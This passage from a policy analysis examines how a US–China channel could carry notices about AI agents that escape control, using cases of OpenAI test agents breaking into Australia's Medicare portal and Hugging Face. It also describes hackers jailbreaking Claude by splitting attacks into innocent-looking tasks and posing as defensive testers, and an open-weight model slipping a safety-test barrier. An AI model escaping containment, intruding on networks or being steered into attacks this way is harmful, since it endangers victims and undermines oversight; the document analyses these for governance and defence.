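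OpenAI took 29 days to report, nearly twice California's limit and almost ten times New York's. But the incident probably did not meet either state's definition, since nobody was hurt. Australian government sources also thought the company was unlikely to have broken Australian law. Even if OpenAI had written within 72 hours of 12 August, Australia would still have waited 57 days.

Companies that know about an incident also have reasons to hesitate before reporting it. Hoefer points out that engineers can learn from a candid report, but a plaintiff or prosecutor can use it to show what the company knew and when. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests but does not give the company immunity for what it admits.

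OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. in a mailbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. It described what the agent had done, said that a review had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, saw it about 35 hours later in a daily check. A weekend followed, and on 15 September they confirmed the flaw, rated its impact "low", informed Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September.

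Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had hacked Medicare, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called how it had notified the government unacceptable (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*). Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right address, and that OpenAI's report did not meet those requirements.

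The address and the agency's own delay both mattered. An email about a "security vulnerability" in a public mailbox looks like any other bug report, and the staff who opened it had no procedure for sending news of a runaway agent straight to ministers. A Chinese hospital might take longer to find someone who understood such a message than an agency in Australia, a close American ally with its own AI institute.

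In a US–China case, a company's press release could also reach the Chinese leadership before Bessent's message did. In Australia, a ministerial aide read on 18 September that OpenAI planned to publish some incidents within six business days, and asked whether the Medicare case was one of them. The agency's security chief said he would seek a promise that nothing would be released without mutual agreement.

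### A time budget for a warning

The Medicare delay did not cause a confrontation, because the Australians had not noticed the intrusion. The Chengdu hospital would notice at once. To make a difference, a warning has to arrive before the victim's government chooses its response:

*D* + *R* + *J* + *T* < *V*

The company takes time *D* to detect the event and time *R* to report it. Officials take time *J* to judge it against the reporting threshold, and the message takes time *T* to reach the people choosing the response. *V* is the time from the break-in to that response. If officials in Beijing want an answer the same night, *V* might be 12 hours.

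The table below uses the deadlines in American law. It gives officials 48 hours to judge and 24 to send, as in the illustrative threshold test. The detection times come from the Medicare case and the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI took about nine days to trace to its own agents. The last column assumes the company detects the event immediately.

| Company's reporting deadline | Medicare detection (54 days) | Hugging Face detection (9 days) | Immediate detection |
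|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days (California) | 72 days | 27 days | 18 days |
| 72 hours (New York) | 60 days | 15 days | 6 days |
| 24 hours (danger to life) | 58 days | 13 days | 4 days |
| Immediate | 57 days | 12 days | 3 days |

When detection is as slow as in the Medicare case, it takes up at least three-quarters of the total time under any of the reporting rules. Abolishing California's 15-day allowance would bring the warning forward from day 72 to day 57. When detection is immediate, the 15 days are the longest delay, and under the faster rules the officials' three days are at least as long as the company's reporting time. Transmission can be very short. The 1967 hotline message took seventeen minutes.

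These are upper limits, and companies can move faster, as OpenAI did once it had identified its agents in the Hugging Face case. But even with immediate detection and reporting, the best case in the table, the warning could take three days to arrive. Officials would have to send a first notice before they had finished judging the event, as the 1986 nuclear convention allows. To use invented figures, if detection took four hours, the company's call one, the officials' part two and delivery three, the total would be ten hours. That would leave two hours to spare, provided a duty officer could send the notice without waiting for a meeting of senior officials.

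None of the deadlines reduces *D*, because they all start when the company discovers the incident. A developer that watches its agents less closely may discover fewer incidents and so have to file fewer reports. SB 53 addresses this only indirectly, by requiring the largest developers to publish and follow a plan that includes how they identify critical safety incidents. The federal guidance recommends tamper-resistant logs, which would help a company reconstruct what its agent did, but the guidance does not oblige any company to keep them.

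The victim can sometimes start the process earlier. If Chinese police traced the intrusion to American servers within a few hours, Beijing could ask Washington about it, and American officials could telephone the few companies with agents capable of the attack. Those companies could then look for activity involving that hospital on that night instead of searching through billions of runs. The answer might still be slow, since OpenAI took four days to make the connection after Hugging Face announced its break-in.

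### Which offices could staff the line

Bessent and He Lifeng cannot monitor a phone line themselves. Triolo told VOA that the technical staff he has in mind could work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Other offices already have some of the necessary skills.

| Possible pair | What they offer | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury and He Lifeng's office | Access to the presidents | Specialists in AI models, and a regular supply of incident reports |
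| State Department and Chinese Foreign Ministry | Experience with sensitive messages | Technical knowledge, and authority over other agencies |
| CAISI and CnAISDA | Knowledge of advanced models | Power over companies; CnAISDA is not a government agency |
| CISA and CNCERT, China's computer emergency team | Practice in handling network incidents | Much experience of how advanced models behave |
| NSA and Ministry of State Security | Intelligence about intrusions | Credibility with each other |

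The AI safety institutes may be less suited to passing reports between the two governments than they first appear. CAISI, the American institute, assesses Chinese models as well as American ones, which Asia Society thinks makes it politically awkward as a diplomatic partner. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is a network of universities and institutes that does no testing of its own, though some members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist. Local Chinese police in the middle of an investigation would also have little reason to follow CnAISDA's advice.

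The intelligence agencies know more about intrusions than anyone else, but they also carry them out. The NSA both attacks and defends networks, so Chinese officials would hardly accept its word that an intrusion from America was accidental. Washington would have the same reason to doubt the Ministry of State Security.

The computer emergency teams look like the best choice for the first hours. Australia's cybersecurity staff had to test OpenAI's claim, disconnect a server and search the logs for other damage, and they did this before anyone told the AI Safety Institute. CISA and CNCERT do similar work. CNCERT also helped write China's AI Safety Governance Framework and works with the CAC, so a message sent there would start close to the officials who handle network incidents. CNCERT has publicly accused the United States of hacking Chinese companies, and CISA regularly warns about Chinese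 hackers, but their technicians could still exchange server addresses and file names without first agreeing on who was to blame.

CISA and CNCERT would need help from CAISI and from Chinese laboratories to explain why an agent had behaved as it did. They would also need permission to share what they knew. A CISA officer who had to clear each notice with Clayton's task force, the Treasury and the White House could spend all night doing so, and a CNCERT engineer would probably need even more approvals. Bessent and He Lifeng could agree in advance on a list of facts that a duty officer may send without clearance, such as the addresses of the servers, the time the agent escaped and whether the company has stopped it. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information, so the list would probably have to leave out how the model works.

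## Whether the other side believes a warning

Even if the American message about the Chengdu hospital arrives in time and says that a company's test agent escaped by accident, China might doubt it, because a government that had ordered the intrusion would have reason to send the same message. Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, wrote in November 2026 that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it was unclear how either government "would assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway".

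Attribution means working out who caused an event and whether they meant to. Investigators usually trace an intrusion to the computers it came from, then look for the person who used them and whoever gave that person orders. With an AI agent, they may find the right company and even the right account but still not know whether the agent did what its user asked. Experts thought even short-lived autonomy could make sophisticated attacks cheaper and create new attribution problems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' (2026) summary of their discussions.

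Neither government would read a notice from the other with an open mind. In April 2025, police in Harbin, China, accused three American agents of cyberattacks during the Asian Winter Games, according to China Youth Daily's *China urges U.S. to stop any attack including cyberattack* (2025). That September, after the United States and its allies blamed Chinese state hackers for intrusions known as Salt Typhoon, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained of politically motivated "disinformation" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025).

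### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much such a message can convey. In its model, a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. If they want the same thing, the sender can tell the whole truth and the receiver can believe it. If their interests are completely opposed, the messages are worthless (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). Thomas Schelling, who had proposed the Washington–Moscow line, noted this contrast in 1960. Crawford and Sobel studied the cases in between, in which the sender reveals only a rough category.

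An example with invented figures shows how differing interests limit what a warning can convey. American officials know how serious an escape is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Chinese officials want the strength of their response to match that figure, but the Americans want a response 10 points milder. If the Chinese believed exact figures, the Americans would understate each one, so the Chinese would stop believing them. The most informative arrangement that can last has two messages, "minor" for anything below 70 and "serious" for anything above. The Chinese respond to each with the middle of its range, 35 for "minor" and 85 for "serious". When the true figure is exactly 70, the Americans want a response of 60, which is 25 points from either, so they have no preference between the two messages. Below 70 they prefer the response to "minor", and above 70 they prefer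 the response to "serious", so they gain nothing by lying. If they wanted a response at least 25 points milder, the Chinese could learn nothing from any message.

Accident notices pose a further difficulty because the receiver doesn't know how far the two sides' interests agree. If Washington tells Beijing that an incident was an accident and it really was, both governments want Beijing to know the truth, but if it was a US attack, only Beijing wants that.

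In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon applied similar reasoning to war. He asks why a government that is thinking of seizing territory cannot simply ask its neighbour whether it would fight. If a yes led to a smaller seizure, the neighbour would say yes whether or not it was true, so the answer would carry no information. A signal is informative only if sending it has a downside that a bluffer might be unwilling to accept. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can send such a signal. They can accept the downside in advance, for example by mobilising troops, which is called sinking costs, or they can tie their hands with a public commitment that would hurt them at home if they broke it.

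In Fearon's argument, governments want to show that they are ready to fight. Washington would want to show the opposite about Chengdu, so mobilising troops would send the wrong message. The principle still applies, though, and American officials need to do something that would mean giving up little after an accident but a lot after an attack. For example, they could tell the hospital how to lock the agent out, since an innocent government would lose much less by this than an attacker, who would lose access.

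### How far a notice lowers suspicion

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives an idea of how much a notice can achieve. All the figures here are invented. Before any message arrives, Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that the intrusion was deliberate. They also believe that Washington would send a notice after 90% of accidents and 50% of attacks. If a notice arrives, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate becomes

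(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 19%.

If no notice arrives, the chance becomes

(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 68%.

The table compares this with two other cases. In one, attackers send notices as often as innocent governments do. In the other, officials count only notices that come with hard-to-fake evidence.

| Notices follow | Chance of an attack after a notice | Chance of an attack after silence |
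|---|---|---|
| 90% of accidents, 50% of attacks | 19% | 68% |
| 90% of accidents, 90% of attacks | 30% | 30% |
| 60% of accidents, 5% of attacks (with evidence) | 3% | 50% |

Only the ratio between the two percentages in the first column affects the result after a notice. A plain notice lowers suspicion somewhat because some attackers prefer to keep quiet. If every attacker started sending one, Beijing would learn nothing from it. A notice with evidence lowers suspicion much further, but fewer accidents produce one, because the sender sometimes cannot find the evidence in time or will not share it.

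Insisting on evidence can make false blame more likely. Suppose Beijing treats an intrusion as an attack whenever it puts the chance of one above 40%. If it accepted plain notices, it would wrongly blame Washington only for the 10% of accidents that bring no notice. If it accepted only notices with evidence, that share would rise to 40%. But if so much is at stake that Beijing holds back only when the chance is below 10%, a plain notice would never be enough, while a notice with evidence would clear Washington after 60% of accidents. This is a reason to send a plain notice at once and the evidence as soon as possible afterwards.

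The officials' initial level of suspicion also matters. During a dispute over Taiwan, Chinese officials might start at 60%. A plain notice would lower that to 45%, which is still higher than in a quiet month before any notice. A notice with evidence would still lower it to 11%.

### When silence looks like guilt

Without a channel, Beijing has little reason to expect a message, so it can infer almost nothing from silence. Once the two governments open one, each can draw conclusions from the other's silence. A government may then look guilty only because its own companies haven't told it about an incident and it has nothing to send.

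Under current rules, Beijing is likely to misread silence from Washington. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that companies in neither country now provide the information a channel would need. Suppose American companies tell Washington about one accident in five, and Washington passes on nine in ten of those reports. Beijing would then receive notices after only 18% of accidents. If it still received them after half of all attacks, silence should lower its estimate of the probability of an attack from 30% to about 21%. Chinese officials who wrongly assumed that Washington hears about nearly every accident would instead raise it to 68%.

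Under the same assumptions, a plain notice should raise suspicion to about 54%. A government that ordered an attack already knows about it and can send a cover story promptly, while an innocent government often can't send anything because no company has told it about the attack. A quick notice with no details could therefore increase suspicion if the sender's companies are known for telling it nothing.

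Economists have also studied messages that the sender can withhold but cannot falsify, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts with cheap talk. In the simplest version, anyone with good news proves it, and the receiver assumes the worst about anyone who stays silent. That inference is sound only if the receiver knows that the sender has proof. An American official may have no proof on the first night of an incident, and it is hard for him to show that he has none.

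A government could reduce the problem by explaining beforehand what it can and cannot see. If Beijing knew that California gives a company 15 days to report, it would have less reason to draw conclusions on the first night. Washington could also send a holding message saying it has asked the companies and has no answer yet. A guilty government could send the same message, so this would delay suspicion only briefly.

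### The espionage campaign of 2025

Hackers have already used an AI agent for a deliberate attack that in places looks much like an accident. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, Anthropic attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The hackers targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and broke into a handful of them.

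The hackers built software that split each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The hackers also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was taking part in defensive tests. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. It mostly used ordinary, freely available hacking tools.

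Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. Claude's findings also included passwords that did not work. Some independent security researchers doubted that current agents could do as much on their own as Anthropic claimed. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thought that humans still directed key parts of the operation.

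An organisation under attack would have seen rapid requests, common tools and some odd mistakes. A runaway test agent could easily leave the same traces. The best evidence of intent was in the hackers' instructions and approvals, which passed through Anthropic's systems, where the victims could not see them. The hackers also pretended to be running a security test, which makes it harder for others to explain a real accident, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test in 2026.

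Anthropic did not publish its evidence for blaming China. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted that the company claimed "high confidence" but did not name the targets or explain how it had identified the hackers. The day after publication, a reporter asked Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, for a response. He said he was not familiar with the details, called such accusations groundless, and said that China opposes hacking and rejects "smears under the pretext of cybersecurity" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025).

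The argument about costly signals helps in weighing Anthropic's account. The company embarrassed itself by admitting that hackers had used its product against dozens of organisations, which makes that part easier to believe. Naming a Chinese group probably did it little harm in the United States, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold its evidence, since explaining how it recognised the group could help the hackers avoid the same mistakes next time. Lin's denial doesn't settle the matter either, because China would deny the accusation whether or not it was true.

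If Washington told Beijing that an American AI agent had accidentally broken into the Chengdu hospital, and offered only its own high confidence as evidence, Beijing would probably give much the same reply.

### What makes a notice believable, and what it gives away

A notice is most convincing if it arrives before the victim has found the intrusion, because a spy who wants to stay inside a network will not announce that he is there. Early notice is weaker evidence against sabotage, since a saboteur could send a warning minutes before the power goes out and claim credit for it later. Early warnings will also be rare as long as companies take days or weeks to notice their own agents' behaviour. An early warning can also expose an intelligence source. If the NSA saw the agent in Chengdu because it was already watching the hospital's network, the notice would lead Chinese investigators to look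 for the NSA. American officials might prefer to wait until the company found the problem itself, but by then the hospital might have found it too.

**Technical details that the victim can check** are the next best evidence. The notice could list the servers the agent used, the times of its actions and the accounts it entered, and the hospital could compare them with its own records. A match would prove that the sender knows a lot about the intrusion, but not that the sender is innocent, because the attacker knows the same details.

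Other records give evidence of intent. They show what task the company gave the agent, what reasoning the agent wrote down, and that no person was approving each step. A government could invent a page of such material in an afternoon, but inventing thousands of entries that match the hospital's own records to the second would be much harder, especially overnight. A company can make forgery harder still by regularly computing a hash, a short fingerprint of its logs, and depositing it with an outsider. If anyone later alters the logs, the hash no longer matches. A matching hash shows only that nobody changed the logs after it was computed. A patient attacker could still run a real test with deliberately weak containment and keep accurate logs of the "escape".

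These records also reveal the most about an unreleased model and how its developer tests it. If the agent got into the hospital's network through an unknown software flaw, the hospital needs to know about the flaw, but Chinese state hackers could then use it against American hospitals that run the same software. The sender could first give the software's maker a few days to fix the flaw, but that would leave less time to prevent retaliation. Or it could tell the hospital only which program to disconnect, which would protect the patients but provide less evidence that the warning is true.

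**Help in stopping the harm** comes closest to a costly signal in Fearon's sense. In one of the 2025 intrusions, Claude created a hidden user account so that it could get back in. A list of such accounts would let the hospital close them, so a government that had ordered the operation would give up its own access by sharing one. The signal is weaker if the attacker already has what it wanted, such as copies of every file. Help also reveals how the agent hides and moves between machines. It could consist of just a list and a telephone number, without American engineers, whom Beijing would be unlikely to let into a hospital network during a criminal investigation.

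The last source of credibility is **a history of accurate notices**. Fearon says in a note that announcements can become informative, even when the sender gives up nothing immediately by making them, if the two sides deal with each other often enough, in similar enough situations, to build a reputation. Washington and Moscow had this advantage with their missile notices. China and the United States start with a poorer record, which includes calls that the American side says went unanswered and China's late answers to WHO about COVID-19. Accidents in one country that affect the other may also be too rare to improve that record quickly, unless the two governments report minor ones as well.

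Twenty notices about minor accidents would reveal to Chinese analysts roughly which American laboratories lose control of their agents, and how. A government that has sent 50 honest notices could also exploit the trust they earned by sending a false one to cover an attack. That risk is probably tolerable, because the lie would work only once and the victim would disbelieve the next notice.

The four features don't all serve the same purpose, and a government that has to protect a secret can choose among them. A list of hidden accounts reveals much less about a model than logs of its reasoning do, and an attacker would lose more by sending it. A government could therefore offer the list in the first hour and decide later whether to share the logs.

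### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic could at least examine its own records and close the hackers' accounts. The developer of an open-weight model usually can't do either, because anyone can download the model's parameters, alter them and run the model on their own computers. Chinese companies have increasingly promoted open-weight models, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep their leading models closed, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

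The developer's country is therefore weak evidence of who is responsible. Hugging Face, an American company, used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to analyse an attack by OpenAI's agents, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. A criminal in Texas could use the same model to attack the hospital in Chengdu. The developer's country is an unreliable guide even when the model is closed. If Anthropic is right, Chinese hackers used an American model in the 2025 espionage campaign.

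In November 2026, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese AI models that people were using in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reported. He didn't identify the users. Earlier he had said of Beijing, "I think that they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are," according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. If he was right, the Chinese government may know even less about how foreigners use them.

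If each government reports incidents involving its own models, as Bessent has suggested, the duty to report an incident involving an open-weight model could fall on a government that doesn't know about it. If someone in a third country used Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, to attack a power company in Texas, Moonshot and Beijing might not hear of it until it was in the news. Chinese silence would then be equally likely after an accident and after an attack by a stranger, so American officials should infer nothing from it.

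Open-weight models have the advantage that investigators can test them independently. American engineers could download Kimi K3, give it a harmless task in a similar network and see whether it breaks out. It might well do so, since researchers said in August 2026 that it had got past a testing barrier at Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese engineers could not run the same test on an unreleased American model unless its developer gave them access. Even if Kimi K3 broke out in the test, that would show only that an accident was possible, and investigators would still have to find the person who was running the model that night.

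## Proposed designs for a US–China AI incident channel

Researchers in both countries have proposed ways to fill the gaps in the September agreement. Some want a standing committee, others want little more than named contacts in each capital, and one group has designed hardware that leaders could use during a nuclear war. The designs differ mostly in how much the two governments would have to do together before the first emergency.

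### A committee modelled on the military safety talks

Godek and Elmgren published their design, the US–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, in September 2026, the month Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York. Each government would appoint a representative to lead a coordinating group. Subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry would do the detailed work, covering both civilian and military AI. The structure adapts the MMCA's, and the governments would introduce it in phases.

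In the Chengdu case, a subgroup would already have agreed on what counts as an escaped agent and written the procedure that American officials followed that night. The Chinese official who read the notice might already have met the American who sent it. The committee would review the case a few weeks later.

Giving industry seats would bring in the engineers who understand the agents, but it might also make the meetings less candid, since companies have little reason to describe their failures to a foreign government and perhaps to competitors.

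MacCarthy and Schonander propose a looser arrangement, in which the two sides would exchange technical best practices without negotiating and would leave export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda. Each delegation would include both senior officials and technical experts. This exchange would be easier to start than a committee. It could prepare for an incident channel but not replace one, because the two sides would still have to negotiate an emergency procedure.

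### A small channel run by civilians

After the Beijing summit in May, Elmgren and Koh proposed a smaller arrangement, limited to notices and technical information about incidents. They doubt that the existing lines would be adequate. They write that a call on the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice and that the people at either end are not trained to judge what an AI failure means. If Chinese leaders wanted an explanation of the hospital intrusion within 12 hours, the notice period alone would be four times the deadline.

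Under one proposal, the State Department would run the American end with support from CAISI, the government's main contact with the leading AI companies. The model could be the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in Washington, which has a State Department director and a senior military officer as deputy. An AI centre could also have a State Department director, with a deputy from CAISI. In China, the Foreign Ministry could work with the CAC, the internet regulator. Alternatively, the CAC could take the lead so that messages reach technical staff without first going up the political hierarchy.

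Elmgren and Koh propose a channel with three tiers of use. The tiers draw on a distinction made by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. Officials would exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep the channel in working order. They would not use it for intelligence, disputes over AI policy or attribution.

The rule against discussing attribution would be hard to follow strictly. If American officials notify Beijing that an American company's test agent is inside a Chinese hospital, they have already disclosed who owns the agent, which is the most useful information in the message. The rule makes more sense as a ban on accusations. American officials could then state which company's agent it was and what task it had, and leave any argument about who should have prevented the accident to another forum.

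The presidents' choice of Bessent and He Lifeng has also made the proposed hosts less obvious choices. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan considers He Lifeng the most logical counterpart for Bessent, but recommends the CAC for a conversation about testing advanced models. He prefers China's economic planning commission, which He Lifeng used to head, for AI policy as a whole. An incident channel could divide the work the same way, with Bessent and He Lifeng supervising it and technical agencies operating it.

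### Chinese proposals

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) proposes starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. She thinks these could grow into a fuller crisis mechanism as both governments build up their expertise. Under her proposal, the two sides would report major accidents, cyber incidents, unexpected behaviour by advanced models and newly found vulnerabilities. A joint technical group would meet regularly to compare how each country tests models and reports incidents.

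That is a long list for two contact points to handle. They could begin with accidents whose effects have already crossed a border and leave vulnerabilities until later, since hackers could also use that information.

Qi Haotian of Peking University is more precise about the first message. His essay on military AI, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, argues that the channel should establish whether an anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", not try to solve a crisis or settle blame. He suggests a minimal template with five entries, filled in here for Chengdu.

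| Entry in Qi's template | What an American notice might contain |
|---|---|
| Time window | From 11 p.m. to 3 a.m., Chengdu time |
| Affected sector | Health care |
| Preliminary confidence in attribution | High that the agent belongs to a US company; still checking whether anyone hijacked it |
| Signs of spoofing (a faked origin) | None found so far |
| Steps taken to contain the spread | The company has disconnected three servers |

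An officer could fill in this form within minutes, and it would reveal almost nothing about how the model works. Proof that the intrusion was an accident would have to come later, but Chinese investigators could add their own entries to the same form and return it. The form would also work if neither side knew where the agent came from.

Dong Ting of Tsinghua, writing in the same collection, addresses faked videos and other AI-generated material that could inflame a crisis. She would add to the existing crisis lines a pause of a few hours for the two governments to consult and verify before either responds politically. Most of the other designs try to get a warning out sooner, while Dong's would give the other government a reason to wait, which could help just as much in the hospital case. She concedes that asking a leader to wait while the public is angry is "politically close to impossible",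 so the pause would probably work best for incidents that are not yet public.

### Agreements based on the Cold War, and a new kind of hotline

Ruhl, who had studied hotlines in *Call me, maybe? Hotlines and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), suggests that the two governments could agree to discuss AI accidents on their existing lines, as Washington and Moscow did for nuclear accidents in 1971, without necessarily creating a new one. On such a line, an American commander could tell the PLA that a drone in the South China Sea had lost contact with its swarm and that its actions were unintended. Ruhl acknowledges that the value of hotlines is hard to measure, because most crisis messages are secret and there is no way to see how a crisis would have gone without the hotline.

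Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence scholars, suggested in 2021 that governments agree on rules for incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. The National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress, recommended a similar agreement. Ruhl notes that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, has also pointed to the 1972 agreement as an example for the United States and China.

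Such an agreement would deal with the faulty patrol drone better than with the hospital. An uncrewed vessel would need the 1972 rules on keeping clear and signalling built into its software, and other ships would need a way to recognise that it had no crew. The two navies could review incidents every year. Unlike a committee, the rules would remain in force if the meetings stopped, although either side could break them.

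The most detailed technical design is CATALINK, a communication system for leaders in a nuclear crisis. It grew out of meetings that the Institute for Security and Technology, a California non-profit, convened at Stanford University in 2019. The Nautilus Institute (2020) and its partners described it as built for "radical simplicity", with as few components as possible, because each extra part could fail or give an enemy something to tamper with.

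A leader would send a message from a small device called a puck, and a second component, the broker, would choose its route. One route would be an always-on mesh network that relays messages over several radio frequencies, so losing one link would not stop them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) argues that a future war would probably involve more than two nuclear powers, while today's hotlines each connect only two. Most nuclear-armed states, and ideally all, would therefore need to join the system, and they would then practise using it before a crisis.

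CATALINK's main attraction for an AI incident is that the recipient could trust where a message came from. The institute's *About CATALINK* lists AI-generated audio and video among the new threats to crisis communication. If someone faked Bessent's voice and telephoned He Lifeng's office about a hospital in Chengdu, He's staff would need a way to tell that the call was fake. But the two governments could authenticate a written notice with much simpler equipment, without waiting for India, Pakistan or North Korea to join. A network that survives a nuclear war also wouldn't help an American official whom no company has told about the agent. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, from the same institute, emphasized regular talks instead when they wrote about the plan for an AI incident line.

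### What the designs have in common

The Asia Society roadmap mostly forecasts what the two bureaucracies could manage. The forecast is a flexible, layered arrangement in which expert bodies would compare how they evaluate models, and diplomatic and national security officials would supervise those bodies. Cybersecurity and the misuse of biology would probably come first, and loss of control over AI would follow only in the most optimistic case. That order does not suit an incident channel very well, because a quick message would help most with a runaway agent.

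Asia Society also points to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which the other designs overlook. The agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Its staff could assess a notice about a model that had helped someone work towards a nuclear weapon, which neither a cybersecurity team nor the Treasury could do alone.

| Design | Scope | Seat | Link to companies | Regular traffic | Protection from political suspension | Evidence cited |
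|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk and Incident Dialogue (Godek and Elmgren) | Civilian and military AI incidents | Coordinating group and subgroups | Industry members in subgroups | Routine exchange on risks, incidents and rules | Regular meetings, narrow scope | MMCA and similar talks |
| Three-tier channel (Elmgren and Koh) | Urgent accidents, misuse and theft | State Department with CAISI; Foreign Ministry with the CAC | Through CAISI | Non-emergency messages | Civilian hosts, formal status | Nuclear, cyber and health notices |
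| Emergency contact points (Xiao) | Major incidents, odd model behaviour, vulnerabilities | Relevant agencies | Better links between officials and outside experts | Technical working group | No new sanctions just before talks | Hugging Face break-in |
| Anomaly clarification (Qi) | AI-linked anomalies, mainly military | Left open | Left open | Regular contact on military AI | Blame left for later | US–Soviet hotlines and arms control |
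| AI incidents agreement (Ruhl) | Civilian and military accidents | New line or existing hotlines | Left open | Notices of large training runs and new military systems | A shared habit of using hotlines | Agreements of 1963 and 1971 |
| Autonomous incidents agreement (Horowitz and Scharre) | Military systems | The armed forces | Little needed | Yearly reviews, if it follows the 1972 model | Rules apply even if talks stop | Agreement of 1972 |
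| CATALINK (Institute for Security and Technology) | Nuclear and other grave crises | Leaders of nuclear-armed states | None needed | Practice before a crisis | Network stays on, though leaders can ignore it | Gaps in existing hotlines |
| Layered arrangement (Asia Society) | Cyber and biological misuse first | Expert bodies under political supervision | Advice from AI companies and their forum | Technical exchanges | Expert staff who outlast an administration | Collapse of the Geneva talks |

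The designs are weakest on companies. Several bring companies into meetings or put an agency in touch with them, but none would make a company look for its runaway agents or report them quickly. Elmgren and Koh accept that poor domestic reporting could cause confusion between the governments, but want to start anyway because mature domestic systems may take too long to develop. Starting early is reasonable, provided the two governments tell each other how little they currently know about incidents at home.

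The evidence for these designs is also thin. Most of it comes from comparisons with nuclear weapons, warships or disease, and none of the designs has been used in an AI incident between the two governments. A practical advantage of Qi's template is that officials could test it in an afternoon with two duty officers and one invented incident.

### Would China gain information or leverage?

One American objection is that China would make its participation conditional on getting something it wants more, as Elmgren and Koh say it has done with earlier arrangements. They respond that a government cannot easily bargain with its participation if it fears AI accidents as much as the other side does. They see signs of this fear in China, where the national emergency plan covers AI incidents and Xi has warned about losing control of technology.

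China accepted the channel within days of the American proposal, and neither government announced a concession in return. This is weak evidence that China did not require one. But the presidents extended the tariff truce at the same summit, and outsiders cannot tell whether one agreement helped secure the other. The two governments have yet to negotiate the channel's details, and the people who do so will also be discussing trade.

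A related suspicion among American hawks is that Beijing uses long negotiations to delay decisions it dislikes. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, reports this view in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* and finds some merit in it, but adds that both governments can have reasons to talk and do nothing. A deadline for naming the contact offices would limit the delay. A notice that follows Qi's pattern would reveal far less sensitive information than the training-run notices Ruhl suggests, so a government worried about espionage should object to the content of particular messages more than to the channel.

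### False assurance

R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* advises Washington to hold talks but sign no agreements. It argues that nobody can tell an AI research programme that complies with a treaty from one that breaks it, so a treaty would hold back the side that complied and give the other an advantage. This is a strong argument against a treaty that limits AI development, but a much weaker one against an incident channel that sets no limits, because a government would not get a better model by withholding a notice.

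The channel could still mislead its users. American officials might assume that no message means no incident, or a government might announce the channel and then feel less pressure to require reports from its companies. Differences in vocabulary could add to the problem. Kimmel warns that Chinese leaders who call for "secure and controllable" AI may mean protection from foreign technology as well as from accidents. He also recalls that Washington and Beijing agreed in 2015 not to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, a promise that depended on intent and that nobody could enforce.

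An incident channel can avoid some disputes over intent by relying on facts that do not depend on it. Whether an agent has left its developer's network is much easier to establish than whether a government "knowingly" supported it. The two governments could also see how much the channel was missing by comparing a yearly count of notices sent and received with the incidents that later became public.

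### A line that a government can switch off

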